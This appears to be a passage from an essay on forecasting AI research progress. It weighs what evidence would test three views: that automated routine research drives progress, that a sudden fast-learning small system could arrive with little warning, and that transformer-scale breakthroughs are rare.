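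To check the claim about routine research, researchers would need to run a larger version of Owen and Bye's test, with dozens of recent methods and human teams working under the same limits, and compare the results with the pace of progress inside AI companies. If progress speeds up for several years while AI still invents almost nothing, Anthropic is right that routine work matters most. If it speeds up and then slows while automation continues, the existing paradigm was nearing its limits. Outsiders may struggle to tell which is happening. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve.

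Byrnes's view is harder to test because he expects little warning. A small system that learned a difficult skill, such as driving, as quickly as a person would be strong evidence for it. Florida's learner drivers need 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. But if a small system that learns this quickly never appears, that counts only slightly against his view.

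Waiting a few years won't settle Alexander's argument either. His estimate implies a 75% chance that the next three years will bring no advance as large as the transformer, so reaching 2029 without one would be almost no evidence that he was wrong.
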